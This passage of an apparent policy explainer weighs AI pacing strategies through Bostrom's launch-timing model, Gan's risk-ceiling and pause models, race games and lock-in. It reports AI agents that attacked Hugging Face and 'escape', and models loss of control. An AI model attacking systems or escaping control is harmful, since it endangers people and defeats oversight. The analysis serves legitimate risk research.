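McAleese puts the switching point at an annual risk of about 1% from other dangers. By his own figures it is closer to 2%, because half the time AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes pose a risk of only about 0.0001% a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimates the total risk from all sources at one in six by 2100. Even if none of that came from AI, it would be only about 0.2% a year, so the second reversal would not happen. But if a year of research lowers AI risk by only 0.1 percentage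 points, the switching point also falls to about 0.2%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and McAleese's figure for that is a guess.

A government that has changed its mind twice should expect that it might have to again. During a pause, for instance, companies could accumulate computer chips and then make a sudden leap when it ended. McAleese suggests measures that help however the argument turns out, such as safety research and better analysis of the risks. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how fast AI should develop.

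In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a more fundamental difficulty, which arises when people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects from an act and no principled way to weigh them. Almost any act also has vast unforeseeable effects. For example, driving to work by a different route delays other people slightly, which may change which children they conceive and therefore who lives centuries from now. Greaves doesn't find this troubling, because there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to be better or worse than those of the usual route.

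Publishing a method that makes AI agents more reliable could be such a case. It may prevent accidents, but it may also make agents more profitable and speed up the development of systems that nobody can control. If the long-term effects are much larger than the immediate ones, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad on balance, nobody can tell whether publishing is better than not publishing.

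Extinction seems to avoid the problem of cluelessness because it is permanent, so we can know that its effects would last without predicting future politics. But this doesn't tell us which policies make extinction less likely. Cluelessness is a greater problem for plans that rely on a long chain of events, such as helping one country win an AI race so that a better world government emerges afterwards, than for more direct measures, such as protecting a dangerous model from theft. Greaves herself has argued, with Will MacAskill of Forethought, that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today, so she doesn't treat cluelessness as a reason to give up.

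### State risk and step risk

Whether delay helps depends largely on whether a danger is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, or a step risk, which comes from making a transition. People living below a cracked dam face a state risk until someone repairs it, so they should want the repair to happen quickly. Refilling the reservoir afterwards carries a step risk, and rushing the inspection increases it.

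McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk. Soon after someone builds it, either a catastrophe happens or the system prevents later ones. A delay can reduce this risk by giving people time to prepare, but state risks from other sources continue to accumulate in the meantime.

AI also creates state risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running, and a ban on training more capable models would not have stopped them. Suppose existing models carry a 0.5% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and the move to the next generation carries a 10% chance, after which the danger is over. A ten-year pause that halves the step risk to 5% only lowers the total risk from 10% to 9.6%. If developers also use better safeguards to cut the annual risk from existing models to 0.1%, the total falls to about 6%. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to care about how companies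 operate existing models.

The distinction between state and step risks is less clear for a long series of small releases, whose step risks add up over time much as a state risk does. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe also has no single dangerous step to prepare for. In such cases, asking what people would do with extra time may be more useful than classifying the danger.

### Developing protective technologies first

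Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The argument for it is mainly that the harm a technology does depends on which other technologies exist when it arrives, and that people can often change the order of arrival even if they cannot prevent an invention. They should therefore try to develop protective technologies first. People can support this approach without being for or against progress in general.

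*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes several kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as better monitoring might do for AI agents. Defensive technologies reduce the harm that other technologies can do, for instance by fixing software flaws before criminals exploit them. Substitutes provide a similar benefit with less risk. For example, a company might use a narrow system that predicts protein shapes instead of a general agent that plans its own experiments.

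It is often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will be protective. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection, which sounds purely defensive. Some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it, because the same technology could be used to push an asteroid towards Earth. The chance that a natural impact will end civilisation is about one in a million per century. If a deflector had even a one in 100,000 chance per century of causing such an impact, through war or an accident, building it would make the total risk about ten times higher.

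AI that finds software flaws protects people if the makers of the software get it first and repair the flaws promptly, but it helps attackers if the makers are slow. The order in which people gain access may therefore matter more than the order in which technologies are invented. Better monitoring could also encourage a company to run AI agents it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defence can keep up with attack. They think some weapons, particularly biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against. This is a serious objection to relying on protective technology alone, but a weaker one to measures such as screening DNA orders, which would be useful even if attackers kept some advantage. Governments can also test a protective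 technology on a small scale before promoting it, to see who uses it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Differential development cannot help if some discovery is both easy to use and impossible to defend against. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many useful ones, but it might one day draw a black ball, a technology with which almost anyone could cause enormous destruction. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball, but building one requires weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which is rare and expensive to make.

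He developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Put simply, the argument runs:

1. If people keep inventing things, they will probably at some point discover an easy and devastating technology with no effective defence.
2. In a world of billions of people, someone will want to use it.
3. Governments today cannot reliably prevent every individual from doing so.
4. Therefore, civilisation will probably be devastated unless governments become much better at prevention and international cooperation.

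The second premise is hard to deny. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to use such a technology, that would be 800 people. The first premise is speculative, because nobody knows whether such a technology is possible. AI could produce one by making a weapon much easier to build, although the 2025 randomised trial with novices found no sign that models at the time had done so.

If the argument is right, any model that could give ordinary people such power should be strictly controlled. Computing hardware is currently the scarce ingredient, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. However, a trained model, unlike uranium, is easy to copy. Controls on chips may stop someone from building a dangerous model, but they do little once its weights are public.

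Preventing every individual from using a black ball might require watching everyone. Bostrom's 2019 paper describes a world in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for signs of forbidden activity. He does not recommend this without reservation. In his 2013 paper, he had already warned that monitoring the whole population would itself create a serious existential risk, namely a repressive regime that nobody could remove. He also warned that people could exploit speculative fears to justify oppressive security agencies.

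If a worldwide surveillance system had a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance over a century would be almost 10%. To be worthwhile, the system would have to remove more risk than that, even before counting the loss of privacy and freedom. The hypothesis gives governments a good reason to control a few rare ingredients and the most dangerous models, but it is far too uncertain to justify monitoring everybody.

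### Lock-in and better futures

A permanent tyranny is an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. Most regimes have not lasted. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. AI could help regimes last longer, because AI systems can monitor people constantly and need not retire, defect or sympathise with protesters.

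A November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* discusses whether the United States could also use its lead in rocket launches to lock rivals out of orbit. SpaceX's new rocket could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that the possibility of lock-in makes maxipok a poor guide. They think focusing only on existential risk would be right if every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless, but many futures could fall in between. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, argues that people can influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent during the coming century.

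Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival and, if it survives, the future will on average be 30% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 27% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to that, while raising the average quality from 30% to 31% adds 0.9. A one-point gain in quality would then be three times as valuable as a one-point gain in the chance of survival, though it might also be much harder to achieve.

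Bostrom's definition already covers some bad futures in which people survive. He uses the term "flawed realisation" for cases where humanity reaches advanced technology in a way that permanently wastes most of its potential, for example by replacing people with machines that have no conscious experience. MacAskill and Assadi disagree with him mainly about middling futures. A world that achieves half of what it could is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but the missing half is an astronomical loss on his own moral premises.

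*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, applies this outlook to AI. It rejects the "all or nothing" view that people only have to align AI and can then ask it to solve their other problems. It estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. Once AI research effort roughly equals human effort, a century's worth of technological progress could happen within a decade. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here, and the paper accepts that progress would be uneven. But it treats that unevenness as part of the problem, because courts and parliaments would probably be among the slowest to change.

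People might have to make some decisions before they have a trustworthy superintelligence to consult. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with most of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many groups. It also recommends early work on AI tools that improve public decisions, and on rules for the rights of digital beings and for property in space.

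There are good objections to this broader agenda. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against Maxipok* complains that MacAskill and Assadi attack an unusually strong version of Bostrom's rule. The commenter also argues that showing some better action exists is not enough to abandon the rule unless people have practical guidance for finding such actions. Another forum post, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, points out that longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) have moved towards problems such as concentrated power with little published argument for the change.

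Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree deeply about which values should shape the future. Someone who tries to lock in good values may lock in a mistake. This is a reason to be more suspicious of attempts to choose the final outcome, and to work on preventing lock-in, which people with very different values can support. Bostrom's position is fairly close to this. He thinks we may not yet know what a good future would look like, so we should preserve our ability to find out.

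### Three rival strategies

People who accept many of these arguments still recommend very different policies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces the differences to predictions about what AI will do. Some experts expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others. Some expect that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the economic or military order.

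| Strategy | Prediction that supports it | What it recommends | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Nobody will know how to control superintelligence in time | Monitor chips and stop frontier development everywhere until it is safe to resume | Every major power must comply |
| National lead | A small lead becomes decisive, and the leader can control its AI | Concentrate resources and keep rivals behind | Rivals may race or attack, and the winner may abuse its power |
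| Broad diffusion with resilience | AI changes society slowly, and defences can keep up | Allow wide access and strengthen society against failures and misuse | Some attacks may be much easier than defence |

Barnett and Scher favour an international halt, which they think might last for decades. They would first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if governments decide to. This is the most persuasive part of their plan, because someone who opposes a halt today might still want governments to be capable of one.

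They rate a halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium risk for bad lock-in. But those ratings best fit a halt that works. Bostrom notes that a single defector could cancel the benefits of giving up a dangerous line of research. Governments would also need intrusive powers to find secret projects, and a halt with no agreed conditions for ending could turn into the stagnation that Bostrom counts as a catastrophe.

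The case for a national lead starts from the prediction that AI will soon do most AI research. The first country to reach that point would improve its AI faster than everyone else, so even a small lead would keep growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive. In his plan, once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

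This plan requires the leader to keep control of its AI during a race, when it has the least time for safety work. Its rivals would also have to wait for the offer. If they believe that losing would be permanent, they have a strong reason to sabotage the leader's data centres or start a war first. Barnett and Scher rate every risk except misuse as high. Amadori and colleagues point out that a country that wins might not remain stable. The officials or executives who control the winning system could use it against their own citizens.

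In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that several democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor building it. Each member could check the others, though countries outside the coalition would still have reason to fear it.

Supporters of broad diffusion, such as Narayanan and Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology", worry more about concentrating AI than about spreading it. They argue that if many organisations have similar systems, none can easily dominate, and people find and fix failures while they are small. Barnett and Scher reply that openly released models could help terrorists make biological weapons. They regard the present light-touch approach as extremely unsafe and expect governments to intervene anyway once AI becomes important to their security. Their criticism is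 strongest for models that would give many people a dangerous new capability, but the great majority of AI products would not do this. A country could allow wide access to most systems while strictly controlling a few of the most dangerous.

All of the strategies require developers to protect model weights from theft or to know which weights are too dangerous to release, and all would benefit from better evidence about how often agents escape. Governments can begin this work before they decide which prediction is right. But they cannot postpone every choice, because keeping a lead over rivals and persuading them to join a halt require nearly opposite policies on chips and secrecy.

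### Whether advanced AI is inevitable

Much of this reasoning assumes that someone will build transformative AI fairly soon. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that this belief rests more on assumptions about history than on technical knowledge. They distinguish people who think such a transformation is certain from those, like Bostrom, who think it is likely if progress continues and superintelligence proves feasible.

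The more confident view has a long history. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that competition would help bring about superintelligence, because people would do anything to build it first.

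Predictions that superintelligence is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If two governments each believe that the other will build it whatever happens, both have a reason to race, even if each would stop if it trusted the other to do the same. This criticism applies most strongly to the argument for a national lead, which justifies building a dangerous technology mainly on the grounds that somebody else will. Supporters of a halt reject inevitability outright, and differential technology development requires only that people can influence the order of inventions.

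AI has become much more capable since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea of transformative AI as a product of old habits of thought. But this progress is not evidence that governments cannot stop or redirect development. Whether rivals would honour an agreement is a question about politics and verification, on which AI researchers have no special authority. Fisher and Severini reasonably want a wider range of experts to take part in the debate.

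## Mathematical models of pace and competition

Whether slower AI development would make people safer depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger, how dangerous existing systems already are, and what rivals do in the meantime. Mathematical models can show how these factors interact, but their results are only as reliable as their inputs. The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when many AI company employees asked governments to help control the pace of development.

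### The pacing proposals of 2026

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed American regulation. It defines pacing as influencing when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that slower capability gains could provide an extra year or two for alignment research, testing, and work on understanding what happens inside models.

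Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built several models to test such proposals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's four options for slowing a laboratory. Most of them restrict how the laboratory uses its compute, meaning its chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

| Option | Example | What a regulator would have to check |
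|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the laboratory classifies its compute |
| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models at least nine months old | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

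The risk ceiling most directly targets what people care about, but it is the hardest to enforce because nobody can measure a monthly risk of extinction. The other three are easier to check, but it is unclear how much they would improve safety. A variant of the pause, closer to what Amodei has in mind, would move the freed compute to safety research instead of customers.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

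Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched. He leaves future generations out of the calculation, although they dominated his argument in *Astronomical Waste*. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die without an enormous advance in medicine.

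Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, indefinitely. Their life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

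That number comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This is still well above the 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the latest AI Impacts survey, so the test favours launching now over never launching even if medical progress is modest. But few people who want caution oppose ever building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

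He also notes that x could stand for the share of people who die. A launch that killed 97% of humanity, about 8 billion people, and gave each survivor 1,400 years of life would then count as a slight improvement. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so average life expectancy must leave out something important about how the years are distributed.

The more useful part of the paper lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Let p be the current probability that a launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

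r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that a year of research removes. The right side is roughly the chance that a given person dies during the year and so misses a launch that would have gone well. If the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year gains about 5 percentage points and loses just over 1. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%, when the two sides are equal.

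Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

For most starting risks, the recommended delay is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people continue to die. Under the formula, it is therefore best to launch immediately with a 50% chance of killing everyone if research would remove only 1% of that risk each year.

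The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with seventy years left should wait until it falls to 11%.

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it widely. Researchers can then study the real system and use its help, though the easy gains run out after about a year. It is therefore often best to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests make such a pause more valuable if people act on the results.

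### What the calculation leaves out

Besides a long life for themselves, many people alive today want a future for their children, and many would mind the end of humanity even if they expected to die first. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young also care about the old, who gain from an early launch. But nothing similar offsets concern for humanity's survival, and even a small amount of it can justify a much longer delay. In the table's case of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

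If future generations count as much as present ones, ordinary deaths hardly affect the timing. The main risk of waiting is then the chance, b per year, that some other disaster destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when the AI risk, p, falls to b/(b + r). If b is 0.2% a year, which is about as high as Toby Ord's estimates would allow, the AI risk should be below 2% before launch. Starting from 20%, that takes about 22 years. If the only other dangers are natural ones such as asteroids, at 0.0001% a year, the wait is about 94 years. These figures optimistically assume that research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades. However, the change from 8 months to decades comes entirely from the choice of whose lives to count.

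The model also largely leaves out other routes to a long life. If ordinary medicine, or AI well short of superintelligence, slowed ageing, people could wait much longer with less risk of dying first. Bostrom calculates the delays for a world in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, but he does not estimate how likely that is or factor it into the main result. He also assumes that a successful launch benefits everyone. A small group that controlled a superintelligence might keep the benefits for itself, or treat everyone else so badly that survival was worse than death. Either possibility lowers the break-even risk.

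He says, correctly, that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers will remember the comparison with surgery more easily than this caveat. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone.

Much of the paper's practical force comes from a separate list of ways a pause could go wrong. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people would be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A national security exemption could shift the work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. Bostrom is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead to take extra care, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. However, it is possible only if a developer has a lead,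 and he estimates that current leads are a few months.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

Economists had already found a reason to doubt that slower progress is safer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which builds up over time, from step risk, which comes with progress itself. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous range of technology to reach safety. If it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long in that range, which halves the state risk but leaves the step risk unchanged because the steps are the same.

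Suppose the crossing takes ten years at normal speed, with a hazard of 1% a year from existing technology and 1% a year from advancing. The cumulative hazard is 0.20. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which here is 18%. At double speed the crossing takes five years, so existing technology contributes 0.05 instead of 0.10. Advancing still contributes 0.10 because it involves the same steps, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 14%.

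Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people will sacrifice more consumption for safety as growth makes them richer. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, so it can make humanity more likely to survive in the long run even if it raises the danger in the short run.

The result fails if going faster raises the yearly hazard steeply enough. The example assumed that doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard from advancing. If doubling the speed instead quadruples that hazard, because people skip tests and have no time to learn from one system before building the next, advancing adds 4% a year for five years, or 0.20. The total hazard then rises to 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe to 22%. The result can also fail if safety research needs calendar time, so that a faster crossing leaves people with less knowledge at each step, or if governments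 do not spend more on safety as their countries grow richer.

All three failures seem plausible for AI. OpenAI's quick return to testing before the Hugging Face attack looks more like haste than necessity. The Trammell and Aschenbrenner argument is more convincing against a slowdown in which researchers learn nothing.

### How much risk to accept and how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them. Suppose it raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people can stop at any time and keep their gains. They should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption (10% ÷ 1%), because the gain from another year of growth then equals the expected loss from extinction.

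Suppose a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. That figure reaches ten sooner if extra money loses its value faster. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If the dollar is worth only a quarter as much, they should stop after about four and a half years, accepting a risk of about 4%.

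Both assumptions about money are common in economics, so we cannot use the model to decide whether a 10% risk is acceptable. It does show that once people are fairly well off, more wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction. Longer life is a better reason, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra dollars. Bostrom points out that when Jones assumes that AI reduces ordinary deaths, the acceptable risk rises a great deal.

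In later work, Jones asks how much people should spend to reduce the risk. US agencies commonly value a prevented death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American output per head, or roughly 5% of output a year if spread over twenty years. In most of the cases Jones considers, the best level of spending is at least 1% of output. These figures exclude benefits to future generations.

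The 5% is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, so a programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would justify spending a tenth as much.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Gan builds a model around the productivity of safety research. In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling, and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year later than it would have without regulation. The regulator makes the second promise because a rival might otherwise take the lead. It has to choose the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

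The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. Compute doubles every six months throughout.

The time needed for safety research can be worked out in a few steps:

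1. With no safety research at all, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies.
2. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. That is 5.84 halvings, because 2 multiplied by itself 5.84 times is about 57.
3. If the laboratory put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take about 2.94 months.
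4. The minimum is therefore about 17.2 months.

The regulator has 30 months, 18 at normal speed plus the year of delay, so both promises look feasible. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no rule can keep both. Reordering the work would not help, because the laboratory would still lack the knowledge it needs at the end.

Even 57% is not enough in practice, because the laboratory also has to develop the new models. Gan proposes a plan called learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory spends all its compute on safety research for the first year and then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development work that would have taken half of the original compute takes only an eighth of the new total, and the rest can go to safety research. The laboratory can keep both promises under this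 plan if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed under the model's standard assumptions.

The drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all of the value over two years but only 13% over five, because compute and quality grow so much that most of the five-year value comes late. The two-year figure is more informative for a company that would have to survive those 30 months without revenue.

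If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the model assumes, the laboratory would need to spend only 7.5 months on safety alone. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, with the catastrophe risk still at 8%. Evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore very valuable to customers and everyone else.

The ceiling limits risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly worse than with no regulation. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would more directly address what people want to prevent.

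### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgements by one group, the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the number of companies and the one year a rival would need to catch up. The group also guessed that a strict regime of outside risk assessment would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan works backwards from this guess. He treats the regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that research would have to remove 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month for the risk to fall to 40%.

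The 8% risk that remains under learn-then-replay therefore follows from the group's belief that a delay would work fairly well, combined with assumptions about compute and research. It is not independent evidence that a delay would work. Gan says that the numbers are not estimates.

The 75% full-speed risk is also far higher than most forecasts. If it were 25%, with the same ceiling and research productivity, the final hazard would be 12 times the ceiling instead of 57 times, and the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17.2 to about 10.5 months. Gan also tests a lower risk, but he lowers the ceiling in proportion, which leaves the required productivity unchanged. Both calculations are correct, though a regulator who believed in the lower risk might reasonably keep the original ceiling and accept a shorter delay.

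The best time for a pause, and the risk that remains after it, also depend on whether knowledge gained from weak models still applies to strong ones. With full transfer, the best time for a 12-month safety pause is right at the start, and it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes useless over the period and research becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time is just after month 9, and the pause leaves a risk of 27%. The choice between learning first and Bostrom's late pause therefore depends on how well knowledge transfers, which experiments could help to determine. Researchers could train a safeguard on one generation of models and measure how much protection it gives the next.

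Under a strict ceiling, a late pause also cannot undo a breach that has already happened, and by then the current model may be too dangerous to leave running while people study it.

Among the AI Futures Project's options, compute floors, pauses and lags fix the length of the delay, so the risk depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling fixes the risk, so the length of the delay depends on that productivity instead. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the ceiling would use up 25 months of lead instead of 12, and at a quarter it would use up 52. Few governments would keep to such a ceiling while a rival was catching up.

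If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. Compute floors then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models. The lag raises it by 16.8 points, because it delays development most towards the end, when the models are most dangerous. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about speeding up, applied to slowing down.

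### Why competitors may take too little care

That model treats the rival only as a deadline, but real rivals make choices that depend on each other. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or race. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize is 5% if both are careful, 25% if one races and 40% if both do. Their expected gains are shown below, with A's first.

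| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 47.5, 47.5 | 7.5, 67.5 |
| **A races** | 67.5, 7.5 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A gains more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 30 each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither laboratory is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

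In the table, a laboratory loses only the prize if there is a catastrophe. Let L be the further loss that each laboratory suffers, in the same units. If L is above 100, a laboratory with a careful rival does better by being careful too, and if L is above 150, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes, or a government that has to protect its own citizens, will have a larger L than a company that thinks only of its profits. Neither is likely to count in full the harm to everyone else, so even a laboratory that makes no mistakes may take too little care from humanity's point of view.

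*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has several competing teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about one another's progress. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that sacrificing a little safety might be enough to win, whereas a team that doesn't know its rivals' progress has less reason to take the risk. This is a problem for proposals that ask companies to be more open, although companies can be open about safety measures without revealing who is ahead.

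The "suicide region" model explains why fear of a catastrophe might not stop a race. It treats the competition for artificial general intelligence as a race to act first, in which both sides suffer if the technology goes wrong. Suppose, in the example above, that the risk is 40% whether one laboratory races or both do. If B is racing anyway, A expects 30 − 0.4L from racing and 6 − 0.4L from being careful. A's expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the comparison, and A races however large L is. With L at 100, each laboratory expects to lose 10 if both race, but would expect to lose 34 if it alone held back.

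A warning shot would not change this. If an accident persuaded both laboratories that the risk was 50%, each would still do better by racing than by holding back alone. A penalty that fell only on a laboratory that raced would change it, and in this example the penalty would have to be more than 24.

However, a moratorium can also hold with the same numbers. When L is 100, each laboratory expects 42.5 if both are careful, while one that raced alone would expect only 14. Each would therefore keep to a moratorium out of self-interest if it trusted the other to do the same, and would race if it did not. An agreement only has to convince each side that the other will hold back, which is much easier than overcoming the temptation to cheat in the original payoff table, where there is no extra loss. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how dangerous governments and companies think the race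 is.

Newer models, such as the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), also make the rival a decision-maker, which can change the advice a regulator should follow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to its model, six months behind the first and developing at full speed. In this model, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on research models in the leading country lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the total risk in the world. Both rules slow the leader most at the end of the period, when systems are already very dangerous and the rival can catch up. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly and avoid this effect.

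In the same model, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. At first, 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. This is somewhat reassuring because a leader could pause for longer than its lead before a rival caught up.

### Growing compute and an agreed pause

If both countries pause, neither falls behind and both can continue safety research, but each might still gain by developing in secret. In Gan's model, a pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Monitoring works only if a country that catches its rival cheating still has time to respond, and growing compute reduces that time.

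Companies and governments keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later has more of them. If compute doubles every six months, a secret programme that would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause would need only 5.74 months two years later, even though the capability gap is the same. The model requires at least 6.89 months of warning, so the agreement can hold until about month 19, after which it becomes too expensive to police.

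| Assumption | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides commit to matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

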